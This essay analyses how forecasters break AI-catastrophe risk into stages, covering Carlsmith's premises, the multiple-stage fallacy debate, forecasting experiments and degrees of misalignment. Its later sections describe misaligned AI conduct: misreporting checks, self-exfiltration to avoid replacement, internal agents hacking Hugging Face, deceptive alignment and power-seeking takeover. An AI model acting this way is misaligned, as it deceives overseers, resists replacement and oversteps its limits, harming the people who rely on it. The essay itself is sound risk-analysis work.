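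Carlsmith's premises are jointly sufficient for catastrophe, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound on the risk. Soares's three conditions are supposed to be necessary for survival, which would make their product an upper bound on the chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that they clearly aren't certain to be necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years' warning, and a research community that isn't especially competent might still solve a fairly easy problem. If humanity is certain to survive when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance when at least one is missing, the probability of survival is 22.5% plus 30% of the remaining 77.5%, or about 46%.

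Carlsmith nevertheless said that he found the example helpful, along with the general advice to compare a demanding account of survival with a demanding account of catastrophe. The advice is useful to pessimists as well, because assigning middling probabilities can also push an estimate up. If any one of n alternatives would be enough, and each gets 50% on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, the total is 1 − 1/2^n. Three alternatives give 87.5% and six give 98.4%. Somebody who lists six ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each 50% for lack of a better estimate will conclude that we are almost certainly doomed, with no better evidence than somebody who gives 50% to each of six necessary stages and gets 1.6%.

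### Whether three stages are too many

Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require several things to happen. He thought the argument for AI catastrophe had at least two stages, since somebody has to build the AI and everybody has to die (or lose control) as a result. He was inclined to call three stages "pretty minimal", because reasonable people also disagree about whether alignment is hard. With so few stages, he said, it seems wrong to claim that extra ones were added to lower the final probability.

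This is persuasive for three stages and less so for six. As he pointed out, practically any story of AI catastrophe implies the last three of his six premises, starting with the trillion dollars of damage. Listing them separately has the virtue of ruling out almost no scenarios, but it gives the forecaster three chances to assign a middling probability to what is nearly a single event.

Soares accepted that some arguments have this structure, but disputed which side of the question has it. In his view, survival needs many things to go right. He argued that a forecaster who assumes survival whenever one premise fails will estimate its probability far too high, unless they are very good at giving extreme conditional probabilities, and he saw no sign of that skill in Carlsmith's numbers. Carlsmith offered another breakdown, with only two stages. The first is whether human-level AI arrives by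 2070, and the second is whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what happens if it does. This leaves only two probabilities to multiply, but the whole dispute remains in the second stage.

### "Hero Licensing"

Yudkowsky (2017) would still object if the list were shorter. His *Hero Licensing* is an imaginary dialogue set in 2010, in which a younger Yudkowsky is starting to write a Harry Potter story. A masked stranger describes the story as a great success, including becoming the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website, and the younger Yudkowsky thinks there is a 10% chance of it doing that well. A critic, Pat Modesto, finds this absurd. Pat asks him for the most important factors and gives probabilities for four of them: 80% that he stays enthusiastic, 50% that he writes fast enough, 25% that the story on the page is as good as the one in his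 head, and 50% that he learns quickly enough to make up for his weaknesses. The product is 5%, half of Yudkowsky's figure, and Pat has not yet considered whether readers will like the story.

Yudkowsky's character objects that the factors depend on one another, since an author who stays enthusiastic will probably write faster. Pat offers to ask instead for the chance of writing fast enough *given* continued enthusiasm. The character replies that Pat would have come up with exactly the same numbers, because the same instinct to pick something low and reasonable-sounding would have been at work. He also objects that the factors don't all have to go right. He could win an audience early, lose his speed, and still succeed, and people try harder when things go badly and repair what has broken. He says he has never seen an informal breakdown of this kind in which the conclusion really required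 every premise.

The masked stranger, who is Yudkowsky a few years older, goes further. He argues that anyone who lists four factors, let alone ten, has in effect answered "no" in advance to most questions about the real world. One could try to correct for this by raising every probability, but he doesn't think the method is "worth repairing". He still finds it useful to list the ways a project might fail, in order to decide what to do about each of them, and objects only to multiplying their probabilities.

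Instead, the younger Yudkowsky looks for betting odds that make him nervous. He would bet $1 on the story succeeding if he could win $20, and he would start to feel nervous about betting against it if he had to risk $4 to win $1. The geometric mean of 20 to 1 and 4 to 1 is close to 9 to 1, which gives the 10%. He admits that the figure comes from intuition, but he has practised that intuition on questions with known answers.

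Yudkowsky published the dialogue after the story had succeeded, and he wrote Pat's lines as well as his own, so it can't count as a test of the two methods. Even within the dialogue, multiplying did better than Pat's earlier approach. Pat got 1 in 1,000 by counting the competing authors and 1 in 20 by multiplying. The second estimate is within a factor of two of the figure Yudkowsky defends.

The proposed substitute also suits predictions about fan fiction better than predictions about extinction. Practice at betting improves a person's judgement because they learn whether they were right, and nobody can get that feedback on human extinction. The stranger himself warns against demanding too much of such numbers, especially by assigning several of them to complicated conditional events. That is a fair criticism of the three-stage calculation, but a single gut feeling about extinction also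 relies on intuition for a difficult judgement.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's original post, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the first superforecasters, defended multiplying, recalling that the project's top forecasters used the method all the time. Another commenter complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" is ambiguous. It could mean that breaking an event into stages is a mistake, or that people make particular mistakes when they do so, and the ambiguity lets critics dismiss an estimate without identifying anything wrong with it. This seems right, and it is a good reason to ask critics which number they would change.

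### Five stages in a book review

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog disputed this in a review, listing five things that might each save us if the others fail.

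| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough by default | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods that work | 70% | 30% |
| An alarming near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

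The probabilities in the right-hand column multiply to 2.6%, his estimate of the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He thinks it would be insane to accept that risk, and he puts the chance of catastrophe through misuse at about 8%. He also notes that five stages at 90% each multiply to only 59%, and five at 80% to about a third, which he takes as a reason to doubt that doom is nearly certain.

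In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes the blogger's answer to the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger agrees that people can make anything look improbable with enough stages and enough false modesty, but says they make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply the many probabilities that an argument needs. The blogger doesn't think he is committing the fallacy, because he explicitly assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. He thinks it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies even if people build misaligned agents and get no warning, whereas Trump would very likely have got through the rest of Silver's stages once he had got through three.

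Harms thinks that saying "given the earlier stages" is not enough, and his best evidence is a case of double counting. To defend the 70% for better methods, the blogger mentions directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning (rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour) and training it in many different environments. But that stage assumes that ordinary training of this sort has already failed. As a rough estimate, correcting this error in method would double the total to 5.2% if the failure of ordinary training should lower the chance for better methods from 70% to 40%.

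Harms also asks why the blogger separates these stages when he could merge them into one with a 91% chance of success. Merging them doesn't change the arithmetic, since 30% of 30% is 9%. But it is a useful check, because somebody who readily says 70% twice may hesitate to say that alignment has a 91% chance of working out one way or another. If the blogger would give the merged stage only an 80% chance of success, his total should be 5.8%.

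Harms also objects to the method behind the blogger's remark that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases generally turn out, without looking into its details. Harms imagines asking, for every year of the next hundred, whether humanity survives superintelligence that year given that it survived the year before. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think 99% a reasonable outside view. A hundred such answers imply a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This is the mirror error again, and it can arise with any default figure, not only 50%, if the figure is chosen without regard to how many times it will be used.

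The complaint about omitted routes is also about method, but it has less force here. Harms mentions misuse, a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones, gradual disempowerment, and routes nobody has thought of. The blogger had already counted misuse separately and offered the 2.6% as the risk from misaligned AI, so only the other routes could be missing from his figures.

Harms's objection to the near-miss stage combines both kinds of disagreement. He says the blogger wants the AI to be strong enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch it and shut it down. He then lists five things that have to happen: the AI is frightening, people notice, they band together, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. Borrowing the blogger's own calculation, he says five steps at 80% each come to about a third, so 60% is far too confident. The joke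 is fair, but his calculation repeats the blogger's mistake of treating the steps as independent when they share a common cause. People frightened enough to band together are also more likely to win and to insist on a ban. The ban also does not have to be permanent, because in Harms's own paraphrase of this stage it only has to slow development until somebody solves alignment. Using his figure of a third anyway raises the blogger's total from 2.6% to 4.4%.

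Much of the rest of Harms's reply is about AI, and someone could accept it all, keep the five stages and just change the probabilities. He believes that training on human approval teaches an AI to tell people what they want to hear, so slaveholders using it would get an AI that argued for slavery. He thinks today's systems look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. He later conceded that the blogger had probably meant present methods in general, so part of this criticism might miss. But if ordinary training covers all present methods, even fewer of them are left for the next stage, and the double counting gets worse. Harms also doubts that a disaster would lead to a ban, since Chernobyl didn't end nuclear power, and thinks governments would more likely take over the research and race each other. He expects a superintelligence to have money, human helpers and access to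 laboratories.

Harms would replace the five stages with two: we might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if we do build it, it might be fine. This separates out the book's claim, which is only about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. The blogger gives that claim a probability of 2.9%, or 7.2% if nobody would shut down a misaligned system. Harms considers anyone below 5% on this question overconfident or uninformed, and correcting the double counting would by itself raise the blogger's 2.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the near-miss stage to a third as well would raise it to just under 10%. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is at about 99% for a superintelligence built without a breakthrough in alignment. No correction to the multiplication brings the blogger close to that, and to move him further Harms has to convince him about training, warnings and what a superintelligence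 could do.

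## What experiments show about breaking a forecast into parts

Harms and the blogger disagreed about one set of numbers for one event, and there was no right answer to check the numbers against. Psychologists have tested how people judge a whole and its parts when a right answer exists, and more recently researchers have run similar tests on AI forecasters.

### Overestimating the whole

In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between pairs of bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although it wins 48% of the time and the first wins 50%. Most also preferred the first bet to one that paid if they drew red at least once in seven draws from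 a bag in which 10% were red, which wins 52% of the time. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people make both mistakes because they start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it enough for the number of draws.

If people think about AI in this way, they will overestimate the probability that every stage happens when they guess it directly, and multiplying the probabilities of the stages will correct the error. They will also underestimate the probability that at least one of several routes leads to catastrophe, and this error can be severe. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than A alone or B alone, although it must be at least as likely as each.

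Professional forecasters make the corresponding mistake with "and". Yudkowsky retells the best-known case in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, although he dislikes multiplying stages. Tversky and Kahneman (1983, *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*) questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine. A detailed story about an AI takeover could raise probability estimates in the same way.

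How often people commit the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on the events. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report rates of 80% or more for some events and very low rates for others. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeatable events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. So there is no standard amount by which to lower a direct guess about AI.

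One reason multiplying works so well for marbles is that the experimenter tells people what is in the bag. Suppose they had to guess, and put the share of red marbles at 80% when it was really 90%. Multiplying would then give them a 21% chance of seven reds instead of 48%, and the instinct that the bet was about even would have been more accurate.

### Raising a probability by listing possibilities

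Other experiments found that an event seems more likely when somebody lists the ways it could happen. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each would cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with several branches removed. The problems on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

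In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) proposed a general account of such results, in which people judge a description of an event, not the event itself, and a more explicit description brings more supporting evidence to mind. In one of their studies, Stanford students gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

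It isn't obvious what these results predict for the three-stage calculation, because it multiplies stages and the studies added up alternatives. But a list of stages is also a list of ways to survive, as in Carlsmith's positively phrased versions, so by support theory it should make survival seem more likely and the product smaller. A list of routes to catastrophe, such as a takeover, an engineered plague or a war, should make catastrophe seem more likely. This gives some support to Soares's advice to compare a demanding account of catastrophe with a demanding account of survival.

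Both lines of research therefore suggest that multiplying the probabilities of stages will usually give a lower number than a direct guess, but they don't show which is closer to the truth. In the Stanford study the sum for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% to 53%, so the separate answers added up to 126%. Since more than nine in ten deaths are natural, listing the causes made the students more accurate about natural deaths and less accurate about unnatural ones.

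### Testing split forecasts against direct ones

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately by estimating its parts and multiplying them. For example, someone could estimate how many cigarettes a country smokes in a year by guessing the population, the share who smoke and the number each smoker smokes in a year. With ten problems and 280 participants, they found that this method improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. On other problems it often made the estimates worse. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews a different kind of splitting, in which forecasters separate a series of figures into its trend and its seasonal pattern. In a 1990 experiment, a program that guided people through these steps made their forecasts significantly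 better than unaided judgement, and about as good as statistical methods.

None of this involves multiplying the probabilities of stages. The closest recent tests use AI models, which can answer the same question with and without instructions to break it up. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024, using 38 different prompts. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Compared with a plain prompt, asking the models to decompose the event worsened the score by 0.007, and asking them to build up a rough calculation worsened it by 0.008. Neither change was statistically significant.

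In the same data, splitting neither lowered the average forecast nor pulled forecasts towards the middle, the two effects critics predict. With the decomposition prompt, the average forecast was 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the plain prompt, and the average distance from 50% was 16.7 percentage points, compared with 13.4. This is a weak test of the critics' claim, though, because many of the questions (such as whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week's time) don't break into stages, and the models are now at least two generations out of date.

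*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting questions improved forecasts. For each of 500 questions about late 2025, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, received these forecasts before forecasting the original question. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of resamplings of the data. Some of the gain might have come from doing the subquestion research two days later.

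The improvement was entirely in calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of events. The model became slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. We would expect this if subquestions mainly correct a general tendency to guess too high or too low. But the final model used the subforecasts as evidence for a single judgement instead of multiplying them. This is closer to Yudkowsky's recommendation, which is to list the ways things could go wrong without multiplying their probabilities, than to Carlsmith's method.

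Splitting also depends on choosing the right parts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to name in advance the factual questions their forecasts would depend on. They then ran the forecasts many times and identified the questions on which the runs differed. Across 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the two lists overlapped less than if the researchers had shuffled the items at random. For one game, a model named free throws, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. Most of the models were small, and people may be better at this. Still, capability, misalignment and catastrophe are also questions picked in advance, and nobody has tested whether people's estimates of AI risk depend on them.

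AI forecasters also break the probability rules that connect a whole with its parts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% at 40% and by at least 5% at 50%, and says such incoherence is the norm when models answer each question separately. Standard tests can miss the problem. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rated "A and B" as more likely than A on only 0–10% of items in English. But *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that the model Jev answered the classic version of such a question correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Asking about every part of an event doesn't seem to help. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found forecasts very slightly less coherent when the questions covered all the joint events that make up one event than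 when they were spread across several events.

### The superforecasters and Carlsmith's premises

The closest test on AI risk itself is Good Judgment's exercise on Carlsmith's six premises. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them also AI experts, answered independently. Others then joined them on a shared platform, where they all could compare and challenge one another's views and revise their answers until May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes the results of both rounds.

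| | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 50% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
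| Median of the overall estimates | 0.3% | 1% |

The product of the medians was three times the group's overall estimate in the first round and a fifth of it in the second. Multiplying medians can err in either direction. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two stages, and answer 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each stage is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. If they had answered 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%, the product of the medians would be 4%, while the median of their own products would be 18%.

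The first round resembles the first of these cases. Many people gave a very low figure for at least one premise, but which premise varied from person to person. One superforecaster gave 9% to premise 1, another gave 0.001% to premise 4, and a third gave 0.5% to premise 5. A single very low answer barely changes the median for its premise, but it makes that person's product very low. Among the 20 who gave a figure for every premise, the median product was 0.14%, about a sixth of the product of the medians.

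Good Judgment described the multiple-stage fallacy to these superforecasters in its survey and asked whether their product differed much from the probability they would have given to the whole, and in which direction. For most of them, the numbers alone don't show whether multiplying lowered the estimate. Eighteen people gave a single figure for each premise and for the total, and for 13 of them the total is the product of their six answers, or very nearly. Those 13 seem to have multiplied, so their totals aren't a separate direct estimate. One of the other five had given two sets of answers, which Carlsmith averaged, and an averaged total need not equal the product of the averaged premises.

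That leaves four people:

| Product of their six answers | Their overall estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.007% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 15% |
| 2.8% | 5% |
| 16% | 12% |

Three of the four gave a total above their product, as Yudkowsky would predict, and two of the gaps are very large. But those two people's totals can't consistently be the probability that all six premises are true. The one who said 15% had given the first five premises a joint probability of only 4%. Either the two were including routes to catastrophe outside the premises, or their answers were inconsistent. If they were including other routes, the gap measures what the premises leave out, not bias.

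Two supplementary questions split the risk into fewer stages. The group gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that a loss of control over it would lead to human extinction or drastically limit humanity's potential by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, twelve times the product of the six medians. Having fewer stages may explain part of the difference, but the second question also allowed another 130 years for a catastrophe to occur.

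The answers to all these questions were probably rough. Carlsmith's earlier reviewers had filled in a very similar form, and *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), the copy completed by Leopold Aschenbrenner, asks for rough probabilities of "imprecisely operationalized claims". But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with exact wording.

### Funnels, cryonics and one-off events

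Kaufman's reply to Yudkowsky, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends splitting, a method he uses himself. He says he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided what probability would make him sign up before he calculated it. His figures were conditional from the start. For example, he estimated the chance that his cryonics company would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. He also thought it unlikely that reviving him as a computer simulation would prove too expensive, because a society that had got so far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He saw only one main path to revival, and gave physical revival of the frozen body a chance of less than 0.1%.

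He admits that he made one real mistake in his first version by including so many categories of "other" problems that they alone came to a 75% chance of failure. This looks like the effect in *Support Theory*. He illustrates the general danger with somebody who gives 50% to "we go to war", and also 50% each to war with Russia and war with China. That person can be led to a higher or a lower figure depending on which question comes first.

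Kaufman thinks working through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go more smoothly than such projects usually do. His main evidence is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict sales. They estimate the share of website visitors who will look at a product, the share of those who will put it in the basket, and the share of those who will pay. He says multiplying these shares works a lot better than guessing the final rate.

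He is probably right about funnels, but they don't have the problem Yudkowsky raised. A shop measures what share of people with full baskets go on to pay, so its figure is already conditional. Nobody has a count of worlds that built misaligned AI, so forecasters have to estimate the equivalent figure for the catastrophe stage by supposing that such AI has been built. People do this badly for one-off events. In the experiments in *Naive probability* (2015), participants estimated the probabilities of unique events, including the chance of one given another, and their answers didn't fit together as the rules of probability require.

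Lewis's defence of splitting, that it corrects forecasters who overrate the chance that something happens, has better evidence. Only 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated from news and company reports turned out "yes", while the AI models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. When a large institution had announced a plan and the question was whether it would happen within three months, the answer was almost always no. But this evidence supports correcting only forecasters who start too high. The superforecasters' totals were mostly below 1%, and if they had started too low, more splitting would have made their forecasts worse. Lewis also said that the longest chain he had used in a forecasting question had four steps, and he was forecasting questions whose answers would become known.

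Forecasters of distant events can't learn in time to adjust whether their estimates are too high or too low. An AI forecaster described in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, because every step in a "conjunctive chain of requirements" would have to succeed. The forecast may be right, but nobody can score it for years, and a single result will be weak evidence about the method.

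MacGregor and Armstrong's finding may apply only partly to AI catastrophe, even though the chance of one is very uncertain and, on some views, extreme. Splitting helps with the cigarette estimate because people know roughly how many people live in their country. It should help with AI to the extent that forecasters know more about the stages than about the whole. That is most plausible for the capability stage, where they can follow years of measured progress, and least plausible for what happens after a misaligned system starts to seize power, where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most.

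## Misalignment as a matter of degree

The three-stage calculation treats misalignment as something that either happens or doesn't, like the events in the experiments with marbles and swing states. But AI systems differ in how far their aims depart from what people intended, and in how often and in which situations the difference affects what they do. One assistant might routinely exaggerate how carefully it checked a document. Another might do flawless work for years, then copy itself to an outside computer the one time somebody tries to replace it. Both are misaligned, but the second is far more likely to start a catastrophe. People will also run many systems at once, so the same future can contain both well-behaved and badly behaved AI.

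### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if faulty objectives would not make it misbehave in any situation that the laws of physics allow. This standard covers only information that reaches the system in the intended way. As he puts it, a soldier's loyalty need not withstand brain surgery. He calls a system practically aligned if faulty objectives don't make it misbehave in the situations it actually meets.

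Practical alignment therefore depends on where people use the system. The same model might be practically aligned in an office where it only formats spreadsheets, but not in a bank where it can find passwords. Carlsmith thinks practical alignment is what matters in the end, though he would treat it as a warning sign if a system would seize power in a situation it happens not to encounter.

The kind of misbehaviour matters too. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. People might die, but humanity's future is not at stake, because the system doesn't try to take over more computers or stop anyone from removing it. He therefore defines full and practical versions of a narrower standard, which a system meets if it doesn't seek power in unintended ways.

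Carlsmith expects that capable planners with faulty objectives will usually fail the narrower standard too, since power helps with almost any objective. But he presents this as an empirical claim that could be false. For example, training might produce a grid controller that schemes to favour one town but never considers plans to seize control. He calls this a "delicate dance", because the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, yet consistently ignore this.

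His third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. This compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks, so it can be true or false even in a world with thousands of systems of varying quality, and no one has to decide whether "the AI" is misaligned. The later premises have their own cut-offs, such as a trillion dollars of damage.

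"Much harder" is still a matter of degree, though. Safe systems might take 10% longer to build, or two or ten times as long. A company with a comfortable lead might accept a doubling, while one in a close race might refuse even a 10% delay. Wherever we draw the line for "much harder", some futures on the safer side could still end in catastrophe, and these belong to the omitted routes. Carlsmith puts 60% of the futures that satisfy his first two premises on that side, and his product counts none of them.

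### Adding up the degrees

A forecaster can avoid drawing a single line by listing several degrees of alignment, exactly one of which describes each future with capable AI. The chance of catastrophe is then a sum over the degrees d:

P(catastrophe | capable AI) = Σ P(d | capable AI) × P(catastrophe | capable AI and d)

Multiplying this by the probability of capable AI gives the risk from all futures in which people build it. Here is an example with three degrees:

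| Degree of alignment | Probability | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Partly aligned | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Badly aligned | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.05% |

The chance of catastrophe with well-aligned AI is above zero because, among other things, people can misuse it.

Suppose that two people accept every number in the table, but have to report a single probability of misalignment. One uses "misaligned" to mean badly aligned, and reports 10% for the misalignment stage and 60% for the catastrophe stage. The product is 6%, which leaves out about two percentage points of the risk. The other uses it to mean anything short of well aligned, and reports 50% for the misalignment stage and 16% for the catastrophe stage, since catastrophe follows in 8 of those 50 percentage points. The product is 8%. Judging by their factors,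 the two people seem to disagree deeply about both alignment and its consequences, although they accept the same numbers.

Combining the two definitions is the more serious error. Someone might hear that no current method aligns AI perfectly and put misalignment at 50%, then put the catastrophe stage at 60% because they are picturing a ruthless superintelligence. The product is 30%, almost four times the right answer. Taking 10% from the first person and 16% from the second gives 1.6%, a fifth of the right answer.

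Estimating the risk from a typical system doesn't work either. If well aligned counts as 0, partly aligned as 1 and badly aligned as 2, the average is 0.6. Going by the table, a system at 0.6 might have about a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The correct figure is more than twice as high because most of the risk comes from the worst tenth of futures.

Risk can also vary within a row. The 5% for partly aligned AI might be an average, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in seven-eighths of those futures and a 33% chance in the rest. Moving that last eighth into the badly aligned row would raise that row's probability from 10% to 15% and lower its chance of catastrophe from 60% to 51%. The total would still be 8.05%, so the sum, unlike the product, doesn't depend on where anyone draws the lines between rows.

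The rows have to describe whole futures, because people will deploy many systems. Suppose a company runs 1,000 systems, and each has a 1% chance of having a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, at least one system is almost certainly dangerous, but on average only ten are, and the other 990 might help catch them. If all 1,000 are copies of one model and share its faults, there is a 99% chance that none is dangerous and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected number of dangerous systems is ten either way, but a takeover seems more likely when all 1,000 fail together. Large numbers of agents can fail in the same episode. In the summer of 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test.

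### Whether small departures are dangerous

How much the partly aligned row adds to the total depends on whether an AI whose values are slightly wrong would do great harm. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that it might not. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People would probably still have somewhat different values after thinking as carefully as they could. One person might even reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went.
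2. "Human values" are therefore a region, not a single point.
3. An AI with values inside that region would be no worse for you, on average, than other people deciding the future.
4. A larger region contains values that incentives can keep in check, as they do with most evil people. It is probably smaller for very capable AI, but it has some size.
5. So it isn't enough to show that we can't align AI perfectly. The question is whether we can get close enough, and nobody knows how close that is.

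Grace thinks training could bring an AI's values quite close to human values. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because leaving out one part of it can ruin the future. For example, an AI that knew everything about human values except boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent moment. Grace replies that you could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from many photographs almost never do. They make small errors throughout the face instead, and she can't think of a small error in values that would be disastrous.

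She allows one large exception. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own. Its real values could then be almost anything.

The opposing argument is that strong optimisation turns small errors into large ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world, and physical limits force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a goal that mentions only some of the attributes. It will eventually make the person worse off than any level one cares to name, under these assumptions:

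- The goal gives no weight at all to the attributes it leaves out, and nobody ever changes it.
- The robot keeps optimising until it gets as close as possible to the best achievable result.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one of the omitted attributes can fall low enough.

Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and variety and well-being at 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. A system told to maximise only revenue and engagement shifts resources towards them, which raises the total at first. If it keeps revenue equal to engagement and variety equal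 to well-being, the total reaches 20, the highest possible, when all four are at 5. But the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each, the other two are at zero, and the total is 14.1. The total stops falling there only if variety and well-being can't go below zero.

The theorem applies even if the goal leaves out just one attribute in a thousand, so it is a strong result about omitted attributes. It is much less informative about the errors Grace expects. Suppose the recommendation system's goal includes all four attributes, but gives revenue and engagement 10% too much weight and the other two 10% too little. Full optimisation then leads to about 5.5 each for revenue and engagement and 4.5 each for the other two, for a total of 19.9 out of a possible 20.

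Not every small error is so harmless. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which the reward is correct everywhere except at one stepping stone on the way to the goal, where the system receives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points, but the system can reach it only once every 1,000 steps. Pursuing the goal then earns an average of 0.1 points per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. A system that maximises its average reward will therefore stay there and never reach the goal. The case is artificial, but valuing something useful for its own sake is a familiar mistake, which people make with money.

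*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general result about AI that pursues a fixed goal defined by outcomes, with no direct constraints on its actions. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the results of optimising an unrelated goal and those of behaving at random. Random behaviour does better because a robot moving at random falls over, whereas a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. The paper proves that avoiding catastrophe requires a minimum amount of information about what people want, and argues that in practice this amount would be impossibly large.

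The minimum depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how unlikely it is that the AI could bring about any particular outcome. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to reach any given outcome, a threshold halfway up Marklund and colleagues' scale requires only about half a gigabyte. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a list of alternatives might need millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

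Their theorem also assumes that the AI can't use how good one outcome is to infer how good any other is. They acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to grouped outcomes, where the AI can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. Grace's comparison with faces relies on the opposite assumption, that a system can learn a general pattern from examples and apply it to new cases. The dispute is therefore largely about how well AI generalises what it learns about human values, which these proofs don't settle.

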